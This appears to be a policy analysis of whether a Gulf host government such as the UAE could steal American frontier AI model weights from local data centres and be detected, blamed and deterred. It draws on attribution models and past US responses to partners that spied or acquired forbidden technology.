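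These methods would work well against a company that sold a stolen model to the public, because anyone could query it, but they would do little against an intelligence service that kept the model on a closed network. The most valuable uses of stolen weights, such as hacking and spying, are also the easiest to hide. Victims might notice the hacking but would struggle to tell which model the hackers had used.

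Licensed use also makes theft harder to detect. OpenAI's models already run in Emirati data centres under contract, so an answer from Abu Dhabi that carried OpenAI's mark would not by itself prove theft. A developer could address this by putting a different mark in the copy it keeps at each site. If a model with the Abu Dhabi mark then turned up elsewhere, the developer would know which site it was stolen from, but not who stole it.

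Otherwise, only American intelligence is likely to detect the theft. An informant might talk, or an agency might intercept a message about the project. US agencies have warned about the UAE's wider relationship with China, as Just Security notes, so they presumably watch the country closely. But they would need access to a small group of trusted people, and without it, the theft might never become known outside the host government.

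### Working out who took them

US investigators have previously blamed the wrong party for an intrusion routed through Abu Dhabi. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible action against Iraq, the Department of Defense found that someone was breaking into military networks. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) recounts that the attacks came through Abu Dhabi and that the investigation, called Solar Sunrise, first blamed Iraq. The US sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

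A host government would be a much more obvious suspect if weights were stolen from a building on its territory, because few others would have had access. But the host would control the investigation there. American investigators could not search the building or question local staff without its consent, and its police could lose evidence or falsely blame someone else. The investigators could still demand records from OpenAI or Oracle, and probably from G42 if it became an American company.

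A host that obstructed the investigation would look guilty, but innocent governments also dislike foreign investigators. If officials initially put the chance of guilt at 50 per cent, and guilty hosts refused inspectors 90 per cent of the time and innocent ones 30 per cent, a refusal would raise the estimate to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3), or 75 per cent. If innocent hosts refused 70 per cent of the time, the estimate would rise only to 56 per cent. A refusal would therefore be stronger evidence if the host had agreed to inspections beforehand, because an innocent host would then have less reason to refuse.

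A host that expected suspicion could try to hide its role by using an intermediary to conceal who gave the order, or a private contractor it could later disown. American officials would then have to prove that the host was behind the theft, as well as that a theft had occurred. The UAE's past hacking through DarkMatter shows that such an arrangement is plausible, although that work eventually became public.

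Every extra person who knows about the theft could reveal it. If each had a 2 per cent chance of talking in a given year, the chance that at least one would talk that year would be 18 per cent for a group of ten and 45 per cent for a group of thirty. A ruler who uses contractors to distance himself from the theft may therefore make it more likely to be exposed.

China would be a plausible alternative culprit because it has the means and an obvious motive to steal American models. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019), in *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, imagine a theft of secret fighter-jet plans that appears to be China's work, though others could easily have made it look that way. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence tried to frame North Korea by using North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018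 Winter Olympics.

AI may make it easier for hackers to frame someone else. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, most of whom work for a security vendor, had AI agents imitate known state hacking groups (*Synthetic APTs*, 2026). Between 55 and 80 per cent of the techniques the agents used in successful attacks matched the groups' documented habits. But AI can also sift large amounts of evidence for investigators, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) concludes that AI's overall effect on attribution is unclear. Both points matter less if the thief can walk into the building, because there might be no hacking style to imitate.

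### Being sure enough to act

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Security Priorities* that the US government generally succeeds in tracing major cyber operations, but finds it harder to offer publicly credible proof. A culprit can therefore keep denying responsibility even when Washington has privately identified it. In the early 2000s, in a breach later known as Titan Rain, hackers took Army helicopter specifications and the Air Force's flight-planning software from American military networks. The United States did not retaliate, and Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* puts this down to the difficulty of attribution.

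How much proof Washington needs depends on how damaging a mistake would be. In their 2020 model, Baliga and colleagues assume that the defender gains from punishing but suffers an additional loss if the party it punishes is innocent. If punishing were worth $3 billion to Washington and punishing an innocent partner cost it a further $10 billion, it should act only when it is more than 70 per cent sure. The more Washington values its Gulf partners, the more certainty it will want before accusing one of them. It needs less certainty for quiet measures, such as delaying a chip licence without explanation, because it does not have to persuade anyone else.

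### The cost of being blamed when innocent

Being an obvious suspect might seem to make a government more careful. But if Washington would blame the host for any theft on its territory, the host gains less by behaving well. The 2020 model makes this precise. One of several possible attackers gets an opportunity and decides whether to take it. The defender then receives a signal, which may be a false alarm, may miss a real attack, or may point to the wrong culprit, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom. An attacker strikes if its benefit is greater than

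x\* = Σ (π₁ − π₀)·ρ

Here the cost of suffering retaliation equals 1. For each possible signal, π₁ is the chance that it appears if this attacker strikes, π₀ is the chance that it appears if nobody does, and ρ is the chance that the defender responds by retaliating against this attacker. Adding up (π₁ − π₀)ρ across all signals gives the increase in the attacker's chance of punishment when it strikes. Punishment it would have suffered anyway does not affect its choice.

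For host-state theft, let d₁ be the chance of blame if the host is guilty and d₀ the chance if it is innocent. Theft then pays when

sV − C > (d₁ − d₀)·r·L

This is the earlier correction for false blame, with d₀ in place of q. If d₁ is 0.4, d₀ is 0.15 and r is 0.2, stealing raises the host's chance of punishment by only 5 percentage points. The expected penalty is $1 billion if L is $20 billion and $10 billion if L is $200 billion, so with the starting gain of $2.4 billion, only the $200 billion loss would deter theft. The break-even loss is $48 billion, more than the $31 billion at the top of the estimated range for a chip cut-off. If open models would catch up within a year, the expected gain falls to about $0.74 billion, and the $20 billion loss would also deter theft.

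If d₀ were zero, the expected penalty would be $1.6 billion instead of $1 billion, so the chance of false blame removes more than a third of the deterrent in this example. If Washington were certain to blame the host for every theft, whoever committed it, there would be no deterrent.

The chance of blame also depends on how other countries behave. Baliga and colleagues show that when one possible attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects the others less, so they attack more too. The same could happen in the Gulf. Suppose the evidence from a theft is three times as likely to appear if the host did it as if China did. If Washington thought the two equally likely to try, it would be 75 per cent sure that the host was guilty. If it thought China twice as likely to try, it would be only 60 per cent sure, and it would not act if it required 70 per cent certainty. More Chinese spying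 would therefore make theft safer for Abu Dhabi, even if the two governments never cooperated.

### When better detection backfires

According to the model, Washington can weaken deterrence by detecting more thefts. In one example, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only when it is more than 75 per cent sure of the culprit. It misses a third of Israeli attacks but is sure enough about the rest to retaliate. Saudi attacks sometimes look Israeli and sometimes leave unmistakable evidence. Israel takes 80 per cent of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50 per cent.

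Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss now look Saudi. It can no longer be sure who is behind attacks that look Saudi, so it stops punishing them, and Saudi Arabia attacks more. Because some of the extra Saudi attacks look Israeli, Iran becomes unsure who is behind those as well. It stops punishing anyone, and both countries attack at every opportunity. An alarm in Abu Dhabi that showed a copy had been stolen, but not who took it, could similarly make every thief harder to blame.

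Very precise evidence can encourage attacks if investigators often fail to find it. In an example by Baliga and colleagues, American investigators discover a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use, but can find it in only a quarter of attacks. When they do not find it, they become less sure that North Korea was responsible and less willing to retaliate. The chance of an attack in the example rises from 25 to 33 per cent as a result. Marks in model weights might have the same drawback. If Washington expected a stolen model to reveal its mark, it would be less inclined to suspect a model without one, even if the thief had removed the mark.

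In the model, it always helps to reduce false alarms, to detect more attacks whose culprit is clear, or to detect more attacks while leaving the accuracy of identification unchanged. Measures that preserve evidence about who did what are therefore safer investments than measures that only produce more alarms.

### Whether the evidence would come in time

A thief needs to fear discovery only if it comes soon enough to matter. The Stuxnet worm, which the United States and Israel used against Iran's nuclear programme, made centrifuges malfunction for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage. European researchers eventually uncovered it, according to Baliga and colleagues. Copying a file damages nothing, so the victim has less reason to investigate. If open models catch up with a stolen one in six to twelve months, the copy could well be obsolete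 before anyone noticed the theft.

Early discovery would reduce the host's benefit. If open models took a year to catch up, a host that had to stop using the weights after six months would still have received about $0.9 billion of the $1.7 billion estimated earlier.

A host caught late would still face punishment, but the prospect would deter it less. A ruler who values each year at 90 per cent of the one before would treat a penalty two years away as 81 per cent of its full size. For a ruler who uses 70 per cent, it would count as only 49 per cent, so the $1 billion expected penalty in the earlier example would count as about $0.5 billion. Washington might also care less about a model that anyone could by then match for free, although it would still worry about the models that came after it. Permanent records would let investigators establish guilt even if they first suspected a theft years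 later.

### Which monitoring would strengthen deterrence

The table applies these ideas to the starting case, where L is $20 billion and r is 0.2. The probabilities are invented, but they reflect how each measure would probably change the chance that guilty and innocent hosts are blamed. The host's expected gain is still $2.4 billion, so d₁ has to exceed d₀ by more than 0.6 to deter it.

| Monitoring measure | Blame if guilty (d₁) | Blame if innocent (d₀) | Difference | Expected penalty |
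|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting case | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.25 | $1.0bn |
| Alarms that show a copy left, but not who took it | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 | $0.8bn |
| A different mark in each site's copy | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.35 | $1.4bn |
| Access records that the operator stores in the United States | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | $1.8bn |
| Marks, records and inspections agreed in advance | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | $2.6bn |

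Records of who entered the building and who used the machines help more than site-specific marks because they can clear an innocent host as well as expose a guilty one. The records must be out of the host's reach, or a guilty host could alter them. Counting chips would hardly change the chance that Washington detects a theft or blames the host.

Good security would also reduce s, the chance that the theft succeeds. If it cut s from 0.5 to 0.3, the expected gain would fall from $2.4 billion to $1.4 billion, and site-specific marks alone would then bring the host to break-even. Caps on outgoing data help both to prevent theft and to detect it because they slow copying and give the operator longer to notice it.

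In the published accounts, the July rule did not make the UAE's new status depend on this kind of monitoring. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Upgrades the UAE from Country Group D to Country Group A*, the Commerce Department justified the status partly by the UAE's commitment to prevent the diversion and misuse of American technology. That commitment would not help anyone discover a theft, though a theft would break it.

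An innocent host has reasons to accept monitoring. If monitoring cut its chance of false blame from 15 to 5 per cent, the host would save an expected $0.4 billion in the starting case. It could also show developers that their best models were safe there. It might still refuse, on grounds of sovereignty, to give foreigners access to records about its citizens or its government's work, but it would more easily accept monitoring limited to records from the machines that hold the weights.

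## How Washington has punished partners, and what it might do here

A government that Washington catches may still face little punishment. The starting case set r at 0.2, which assumes this would happen four times in five, but that value was only a guess. Since the 1970s several partners have spied on the United States, acquired forbidden technology or defied it in other ways, and Washington's responses help show whether the guess is reasonable.

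### Partners that spied

In 1984 Israel recruited Jonathan Pollard, an analyst in American naval intelligence. He handed over some 800 documents, many of them top secret, and about 1,500 intelligence summaries, according to *The Jonathan Pollard Spy Case* (Richelson, 2012). Israel wanted to know about Arab armies, Pakistan and Soviet weapons, and the CIA found that Israel had shown no interest in American military plans. But taking the material weakened Washington's bargaining position in the two countries' regular intelligence exchanges. Agents arrested Pollard in November 1985, after he tried to enter the Israeli embassy in Washington.

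A judge sentenced Pollard to life, and he spent almost thirty years in prison. Israel faced much milder consequences. It apologised for what it called a "rogue" operation, but days before the sentencing in March 1987 it put Aviem Sella, the air-force officer accused of recruiting Pollard, in charge of the large Tel Nof air base. American officials learned of the appointment when their embassy was invited to the ceremony (Los Angeles Times, *Crime Now Seen as More Serious*). Washington cancelled a joint air-force course, put the base off limits and threatened to suspend cooperation with the Israeli air force (Time, *Espionage Spying Between Friends*). Sella soon gave up the command, saying that "America wants a head" (Los Angeles Times, *Shamir Sees U.S.-Israeli Tensions Easing*).

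The rest of the relationship continued much as before. A senior official called the affair "very compartmentalized" in the New York Times' *For Israel and U.S., a Growing Military Partnership* (1987). Israel still received $1.8 billion in military aid that year, and the two governments had started many of their joint weapons projects after Pollard's arrest. Washington valued Israel's bombing ranges, its warehouses for American supplies and its pilots' reports on Soviet-built weapons. Congressional sources said in the Christian Science Monitor's *Spy strains US-Israeli ties* that aid was safe, partly because of campaign contributions from pro-Israel groups. The State Department had also moved to limit the investigation, relying on Israeli promises of cooperation that proved false.

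Some of the punishment was less visible. Washington limited intelligence sharing, according to JTA, a Jewish news agency. In an interview published by ADST (2016), an oral-history association, an American diplomat recalled that cooperation slowed "for a while". Israeli prime ministers also spent years asking for Pollard's release, which gave American presidents something to withhold. On his last day in office in January 2021, President Trump pardoned Sella, whom Israel promoted to brigadier general later that year, the Associated Press reported. Ben-Ami Kadish, an American army engineer who had passed secrets to the same Israeli handler in the 1980s, pleaded guilty only in 2008 and paid a $50,000 fine.

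*Prosecuting Project Raven* (Van Grack and Folio, 2021) traces the hacking programme that the UAE later ran through DarkMatter to 2009, when the UAE hired an American contractor, CyberPoint, to help build its cyber agency. The State Department licensed the work but forbade the company to target Americans. Former employees told Reuters that the team first targeted members of the Islamic State, later added foreign governments, reporters and human rights activists, and also collected Americans' messages. When DarkMatter took over in late 2015, some staff stayed on without a new licence and helped it break into phones with tools that needed no action by the owner.

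Disgruntled employees, campaigners and journalists began to expose Project Raven in 2017. In September 2021 the Justice Department settled with three former American intelligence and military personnel, who agreed to pay $1.685 million, cooperate with investigators and give up their security clearances. In return, prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years of compliance. Van Grack and Folio, both former Justice Department lawyers, attribute this leniency to weaknesses in the case. In their view, prosecutors would have struggled to prove that the three knew they were breaking the law, because many other Americans had done similar work under the earlier licence. Van Grack and Folio expected harsher treatment for the next offenders.

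Their prediction concerns individuals, however, and Washington announced no penalty against the UAE itself. It regarded the country as a counterterrorism partner and had brokered the UAE's recognition of Israel in 2020. Three years after the settlement, it named the UAE a Major Defense Partner.

A Saudi operation at Twitter more closely resembled the theft of weights, because it used insiders to copy data from an American technology company. According to the Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged* (2019), Saudi officials persuaded two employees, Ali Alzabarah and Ahmad Abouammo, to look up the email addresses, phone numbers and locations of the kingdom's critics in 2014 and 2015. The day after Twitter's managers confronted Alzabarah, he left the country, resigned by email on the way and kept working for the kingdom from Saudi Arabia.

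The FBI did not arrest Abouammo until November 2019. A jury convicted him in 2022, and a judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $242,000 in bribes. The official who paid him ran the private office of a royal who later became defence minister and deputy crown prince, according to the Justice Department's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*. That description fits Mohammed bin Salman, now the crown prince. Washington, which wanted Saudi oil, arms orders and help against Iran, announced no measure against the kingdom over the affair. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had tried Abouammo in the wrong district on one charge, over a false invoice, as the Washington Examiner's *High court sides with ex-Twitter employee who gave Saudi Arabia secrets* (2026) explains.

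### Pakistan's centrifuges

Pakistan stole technology that Washington considered vital to US security, and soon afterwards Washington needed Pakistan's help in a war. In the 1970s the metallurgist A. Q. Khan took plans for gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium for reactors or bombs, from the European company Urenco in the Netherlands. The Dutch suspected him in 1975, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010). But the alarm came only in 1978, after British customs officials noticed a pattern of odd purchases. American analysts had assumed that Pakistan would try to make plutonium instead.

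The Symington amendment of 1976 barred most aid to countries that acquired enrichment technology outside international safeguards, and President Carter cut off aid to Pakistan under it in April 1979. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan to supply the Afghan resistance. Carter offered $400 million in aid, which Pakistan's ruler, General Zia, dismissed as "peanuts". Congress waived the amendment in 1981, about two years after the cut-off.

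In 1982 Washington sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Zia with proof that Pakistan was ordering parts for nuclear weapons. Zia conceded that the information "must be true" and then denied everything. Four years later the head of the American arms-control agency warned that without real pressure Zia would conclude that he could "lie to us with impunity", according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. American aid continued. When customs officers arrested a buyer for Pakistan's enrichment plant in 1987, the administration said it was too early to conclude that he had official support. A Gulf government hosting the weights could hope for the same benefit of the doubt if it stole them through a contractor.

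In 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, Washington stopped most military and economic aid to Pakistan and withheld fighter jets that Pakistan had already paid for. The restrictions lasted, with some relaxation, until the United States needed Pakistan again after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Washington then rescheduled Pakistan's debts and waived sanctions. Pakistan's offence changed little between 1979 and 1990, except that the country moved closer to a bomb, but Washington changed its response twice as its need for Pakistan's help in Afghanistan rose and fell.

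### Khashoggi and the S-400s

In October 2018 Saudi agents killed Jamal Khashoggi, a Saudi journalist living in the United States, inside the kingdom's consulate in Istanbul. Turkish officials, who had recordings from the building, exposed the killing within days. In November the US Treasury sanctioned seventeen Saudis, but President Trump said the United States would stand by the kingdom, citing its investments, arms purchases and opposition to Iran.

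In February 2021 the Biden administration published an intelligence assessment that the crown prince had approved an operation to capture or kill Khashoggi. It barred 76 Saudis from the United States but did not sanction the prince. Seventeen months later President Biden, who wanted lower oil prices, visited him in Jeddah. In November 2025 Trump received him at the White House during a visit that produced the Strategic Defense Agreement. Washington publicly blamed the country's effective ruler but punished only people below him, so better proof would not have changed the outcome.

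Turkey fared much worse after it agreed in 2017 to buy S-400 air-defence missiles from Russia. Washington warned Turkey for two years that it could not have both the missiles and the American F-35 fighter, because the S-400's radar might help Russia learn how to detect the plane. Washington removed Turkey from the F-35 programme less than a week after the first S-400 parts arrived in July 2019. Turkey had planned to buy about 100 of the jets, and the Pentagon estimated that Turkish companies would also lose some $9 billion in future work on them. In December 2020 Washington added sanctions on Turkey's arms-buying agency and its head.

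Washington removed Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme in 2019, even though it is a NATO ally that hosts American aircraft and controls the entrance to the Black Sea. Turkey was still outside the programme in late 2025, although the Biden administration had agreed in 2024 to sell it F-16s, an older fighter, after it approved Sweden's entry into NATO.

### Do penalties fall on individuals?

The table compares the cases. Exposure here means the point at which the affair became public or, for Pakistan, known to Washington.

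| Case | Time from act to exposure | Heaviest known penalty on the state | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, Pollard | About 18 months | Boycott of one air base, less intelligence sharing | Weeks for the boycott, longer for intelligence |
| UAE, Project Raven | Two years or more | None announced | |
| Saudi Arabia, Twitter | Four to five years | None announced | |
| Saudi Arabia, Khashoggi | Days | None on the state, only on individuals | |
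| Pakistan, centrifuges | About three years | Aid cut-offs in 1979 and 1990 | About two years, then about eleven |
| Turkey, S-400 | None, since the purchase was public | Removal from the F-35 programme, sanctions on its arms agency | More than six years |

In four of the six cases, including all three that involved a Gulf government, Washington punished people and largely spared the state. If every value of r seemed equally likely beforehand, four cases with no serious penalty would give a best estimate of (0 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2), or about 17 per cent. Adding Pakistan and Turkey, which did face serious penalties, raises the estimate to (2 + 1) ÷ (6 + 2), or about 38 per cent. The assumed 20 per cent lies between the two, but six cases are too few to confirm it. Even the four lenient cases are compatible with a value as high as 45 per cent.

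The cases are also not a random sample. Washington may have settled other thefts privately, perhaps by extracting an unannounced concession, and the public record omits any partner it caught and quietly forgave. These omissions could bias the estimate in either direction.

Washington's need for the partner explains much of the difference in punishment. Pakistan is the best evidence, because the partner and the offence stayed roughly the same while Washington's need changed. But Turkey was useful too, and Washington still punished it. Unlike the other offences, Turkey's missile purchase was public, so nobody had to prove it, and it put an American fighter plane at risk for as long as the missiles stayed. Removing Turkey from the plane's programme both punished it and protected the plane. Congress also left the president little room, since a 2017 law required sanctions for large Russian arms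 deals and a defence bill passed in December 2020 ordered him to impose them.

Stolen weights would resemble the S-400 case in that Washington would want to keep the next model away from a host that had copied the last one, whether or not it wanted to punish anyone. None of the six cases involved the theft of an American technology that Washington ranked as highly as frontier AI. The centrifuge plans came closest, but they belonged to Europeans. The June 2026 order against Anthropic shows how abruptly officials can act when they think a model is dangerous in foreign hands. These are reasons to expect a higher r for weights than the Gulf cases suggest, especially for measures that would also protect later models.

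Washington usually prosecutes individuals instead of punishing a partner state, but that option might also be missing here. Pollard, Abouammo and the three men from Project Raven were within reach of American courts, whereas a technician who copied a file in Abu Dhabi for the Emirati government would probably stay there. Washington could still sanction named officials, as it did after Khashoggi's death. To go further, it would have to act against the state or a state company such as G42.

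### What restrains Washington in the Gulf

At the end of 2026 the UAE is in a position more like Pakistan's in 1982 than Turkey's in 2019. The United States is fighting Iran from bases in the region and has already rewarded Emirati support for the war with easier exports. Just Security suggests that Washington may also want to keep hold of a "key swing state" while its relations with Israel are strained. Punishing Abu Dhabi now could deprive Washington of help it needs this month, while a stronger deterrent would come later and partly benefit other administrations. That reason for leniency will weaken once the war is over, as it did for Pakistan, so Washington could punish a host years later for a theft it had forgiven during the war.

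American AI companies also need Gulf money. EnterpriseAM points out that the UAE's stakes in the leading laboratories matter more while AI is largely propping up the American stock market. It adds that two influential investors in G42, Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, want the company to keep receiving chips. They would probably lobby against a cut-off. The US government could punish the UAE without touching its investments, but the UAE could retaliate by withholding new ones.

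The Gulf also offers electricity and land. CSIS notes that data centres used 4.4 per cent of American electricity in 2023, a share projected to triple by 2028, while slow permits and crowded grids push companies to build abroad. Its researchers call the result "asymmetric interdependence", in which Washington relies on the Gulf to expand AI quickly and the Gulf relies on Washington for the technology. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy think the American need is exaggerated, because easier permits at home would solve much of the problem and Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway could supply energy too. They also warn that building in the Gulf could create a dependency like the one on its oil. If they are right, Washington could punish a Gulf host today without much harm to itself, but that harm would grow with every large data centre American companies open there.

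The president's family has business ties to Sheikh Tahnoun, who controls G42. According to Just Security, Sheikh Tahnoun paid half a billion dollars for part of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency business that the Trumps had started with the family of Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy. He did so before the Commerce Department approved the first large chip exports in November 2025. World Liberty Financial also issued the digital currency that Abu Dhabi's MGX used to buy a $2 billion stake in the crypto exchange Binance.

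Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, says that the sheikh secretly acquired 49 per cent of World Liberty and that Trump made $263 million in connection with the deal. She called the July export rule "corrupt". *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC article carried by ChinaTechNews, reports her remarks and adds that nothing in the rule shows that the dealings influenced it.

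The business ties matter for deterrence even if they have had no influence so far. A president whose family does business with the suspect has a personal reason to believe the suspect's denial, and a Gulf ruler may count on that. But if a theft became public, leniency would look like a favour to a business partner, and Trump might punish the UAE more harshly to avoid that impression. He would be freer to be lenient if only a few officials knew.

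Trump's term ends in January 2029. The secret operations in the table took between eighteen months and five years to come out, so a host that stole weights in 2027 could well face a different president by the time Washington blamed it. That president might have no ties to Abu Dhabi and might want to show it.

### What a likely response would cost the host

The history suggests that a chip cut-off might be temporary. In the earlier example, where each year's delivery of chips earned the UAE $1 billion a year for four years, a permanent cut-off cost a patient host $31 billion. If Washington resumed supplies after two years, the host would miss only two deliveries. It would lose $1 billion in the first year, $2 billion in each of the next three and $1 billion in the fifth. Discounted at the same rate, those losses come to about $5.9 billion, less than a fifth of the cost of a permanent cut-off.

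Suppose that Washington, once convinced of the host's guilt, had a 50 per cent chance of imposing narrow sanctions that cost the host $1 billion, a 20 per cent chance of stopping chip exports for two years, a 1 per cent chance of a full rupture costing it $150 billion, and a 29 per cent chance of doing nothing. The host's expected loss would be about $3.2 billion. The odds are a judgement based on six cases, and the dollar figures are invented.

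That would deter the theft of a model that open models matched within a year, with an expected gain of $0.74 billion, if stealing it raised the host's chance of being blamed by at least 23 percentage points. Under the invented figures for existing monitoring, the increase is 25 points, so the deterrent would barely work. It would not deter the theft of the more valuable model in the starting case, which would require an increase of 75 points.

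Nearly half of the $3.2 billion comes from the 1 per cent chance of rupture. A ruler who was sure that Washington would never break with him would expect to lose only $1.7 billion, and deterring even the less valuable theft would take a 44-point increase in blame. The deterrent therefore depends heavily on his fear of a rupture, which would have no precedent in Washington's dealings with the Gulf.

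### Congress and the companies

Congress could punish a host that the president wanted to spare. Just Security expected political scrutiny of the Gulf deals to intensify if the November 2026 elections changed control of Congress. Warren and other Senate Democrats had already called for hearings on whether Emirati investment in World Liberty had influenced decisions on chips and arms sales. Democrats would need a majority in at least one chamber to do much about it, because the majority party chairs the committees, and chairs can subpoena officials and documents. A committee that uncovered a theft the administration had kept secret would raise both d and r.

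Congress can hold hearings more easily than it can impose penalties. In 2019 both chambers voted to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia, partly in anger over Khashoggi's murder, but Trump vetoed the measures and the Senate fell short of the two-thirds needed to override him. Congress got its way on Turkey because large majorities in both parties wanted sanctions. In the Pollard case members had little desire for sanctions, and on Pakistan in the 1980s Congress granted the waivers that the White House wanted, though sometimes for shorter periods. A Gulf host would therefore have most to fear if both parties were angry, as they might well be over the theft of a leading American model, particularly if the copy had reached China.

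AI companies could retaliate without waiting for Washington. Twitter confronted its Saudi insider years before prosecutors charged him. A developer that suspected its host of theft could stop sending new models to the site, erase the ones already there and serve its customers from elsewhere. It could do this without enough proof to persuade a court or an ally, and could describe the move as routine.

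A developer whose weights were stolen would also have a financial motive to leave. Suppose it earned $300 million a year from the site, put the chance of another theft at 20 per cent a year, and expected each theft to cost it $2 billion. Its expected losses from theft would be $400 million a year, more than it earned, so it would leave. A competitor that put the chance at 10 per cent would expect to lose only $200 million a year and would stay, perhaps taking over the first company's customers. The host would then lose one supplier rather than all of them. A joint boycott would hurt the host more, but competitors that agreed to one might violate antitrust law.

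Emirati money complicates the companies' choice, as it does Washington's. OpenAI was reportedly seeking billions from Emirati state investors in November 2026, and a company raising money from a government is unlikely to accuse it of theft. The companies seem more likely to withdraw their best models quietly than to break publicly with the Emirates. Even a quiet withdrawal would add considerably to the deterrent. If the host had a 60 per cent chance of losing services worth $2 billion a year for two years, its expected loss would rise by about $2.1 billion, to $5.2 billion. The increase in the chance of being blamed needed to deter the theft would then fall from 23 to 14 percentage points for the less valuable theft, and from 75 to 46 for the more valuable one.

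### Would an automatic penalty be believed?

Washington could try to raise r by announcing in advance that a host caught stealing weights would automatically lose its chips. It has tried this with nuclear technology, with poor results. Washington waived the Symington amendment after two years. The Pressler amendment of 1985 made aid to Pakistan depend on the president certifying every year that the country had no nuclear device. President Reagan kept certifying this, although the State Department had known about an active weapons project since 1983, according to a memo reported by the Los Angeles Times (1992). Dawn reports that Reagan invoked a third law, on illegal nuclear purchases in the United States, only once and immediately waived the penalty.

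The Wilson Center's documents show a worse problem than the waivers. US officials feared that if Pakistan told them the truth about its programme, they could no longer certify Pakistan, and aid to the Afghan resistance would stop. A penalty that follows automatically from a finding of guilt gives officials a reason not to reach the finding. If the rule raised the chance of punishment after a finding (r) from 20 to 90 per cent, it would still strengthen deterrence unless the chance of a finding (d) fell from 40 per cent to below about 9. In Pakistan's case d was zero for five years, because Washington's official position was that Pakistan had no bomb.

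In 1998 Washington applied an automatic penalty to two countries whose offence nobody could deny. The Glenn amendment required sanctions against countries that tested nuclear weapons, and President Clinton imposed them after India and Pakistan did so that May. By December he was using a new power to waive some of them, and Congress later let the president waive them indefinitely. By early 2002 the list of restricted organisations in the two countries had shrunk from hundreds to 24, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). The law had not prevented the tests, because both governments thought their security required them and Pakistan had good reason to think American sanctions would not last.

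Gulf rulers have similar reasons for doubt. The UAE suffered no announced penalty for Project Raven, and in July 2026 it rose to Washington's most favoured export group without, according to Just Security, making any new security commitments. A threat to end the whole alliance over a theft would not be credible. A smaller threat, such as a year's delay in chips, would be easier to believe, but a host that valued the weights more highly could steal them and accept the delay. Washington could avoid this by announcing a minimum penalty and leaving open how much further it would go.

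The Pakistani case suggests tying the penalty to something officials can't easily overlook, such as a host's refusal to let inspectors in or missing access records that the operator must keep. An innocent host could avoid the penalty by cooperating, so the rule would not make it more likely to be wrongly blamed. Washington could also require a vote of Congress for any waiver, although the votes on Pakistan show that Congress may give way in wartime too.

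An expiring permission avoids part of the difficulty, because an official who wanted to punish G42 in April 2027 would only have to let its approval lapse. Contracts could similarly let a developer remove its models as soon as the host blocked an inspection. A ruler would have less reason to doubt that threat, because a company that had just had one model stolen would want to protect the next.

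## Ties to China as an alternative and as a market for stolen weights

A government that fears losing American chips and protection can keep useful ties with a rival power so that it doesn't depend on the United States alone. Diplomats call this hedging, and it is ordinary prudence for a small, rich state. China matters most here because it makes AI chips, publishes strong open models and wants American technology.

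Ties to China change several terms of the break-even condition. Chips or investment from China would lower L by replacing part of what Washington took away. Beijing might pay for a copy of the weights, or pay the host to keep quiet about a theft by Chinese spies, and either payment would add to the host's gain. Free Chinese models reduce V, and with it the incentive to steal, because they already do much of what a stolen model would do. The chance of punishment, r, may also fall, because American officials hesitate to punish a government that could turn to Beijing.

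The host's loss, L, shrinks as China replaces more of it, but a partial substitute does little to free the host from American pressure. If Chinese suppliers made up a share c of the loss, the chance of punishment needed to deter the host would rise by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − c). Replacing a fifth of the loss would raise that chance by only a quarter, replacing half would double it, and replacing nine tenths would multiply it by ten.

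### The missile allegation and the F-35

The most serious allegation about the UAE and China is that G42 supplied technology that improved Chinese missiles. American agencies obtained intelligence about this in 2022, according to Sevastopulo (2025) in the Financial Times report *China used Emirati tech to upgrade missiles, Biden spies claimed*. Six people familiar with the intelligence said the technology had helped extend the range of air-to-air missiles, giving Chinese fighters an advantage over American ones. Two of them named Huawei as the recipient, and two people said the technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight. Pakistan says it used one of the missile types, the PL-15, to shoot down an Indian warplane in May 2025, according to The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech* (2025).

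G42 called the allegations "false and defamatory" and said the idea that it had leaked technology to Huawei, then its supplier, was baseless. Huawei said the claim was "entirely untrue". Some American officials were also cautious, and they disagreed about whether G42 knew what the Chinese military would do with the technology. Sevastopulo found no evidence that the transfer broke any law.

*American National Security for Sale*, a June 2026 staff report by Senate Banking Democrats, describes the technology as American, but the Financial Times did not say where it came from. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, wanted the US to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE, yet its *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025) still called the newspaper's report unconfirmed. If the intelligence was right, a company chaired by the UAE's national security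 adviser was willing to share sensitive technology with China, but this does not show that it would break a promise to an American supplier, as stealing weights would involve.

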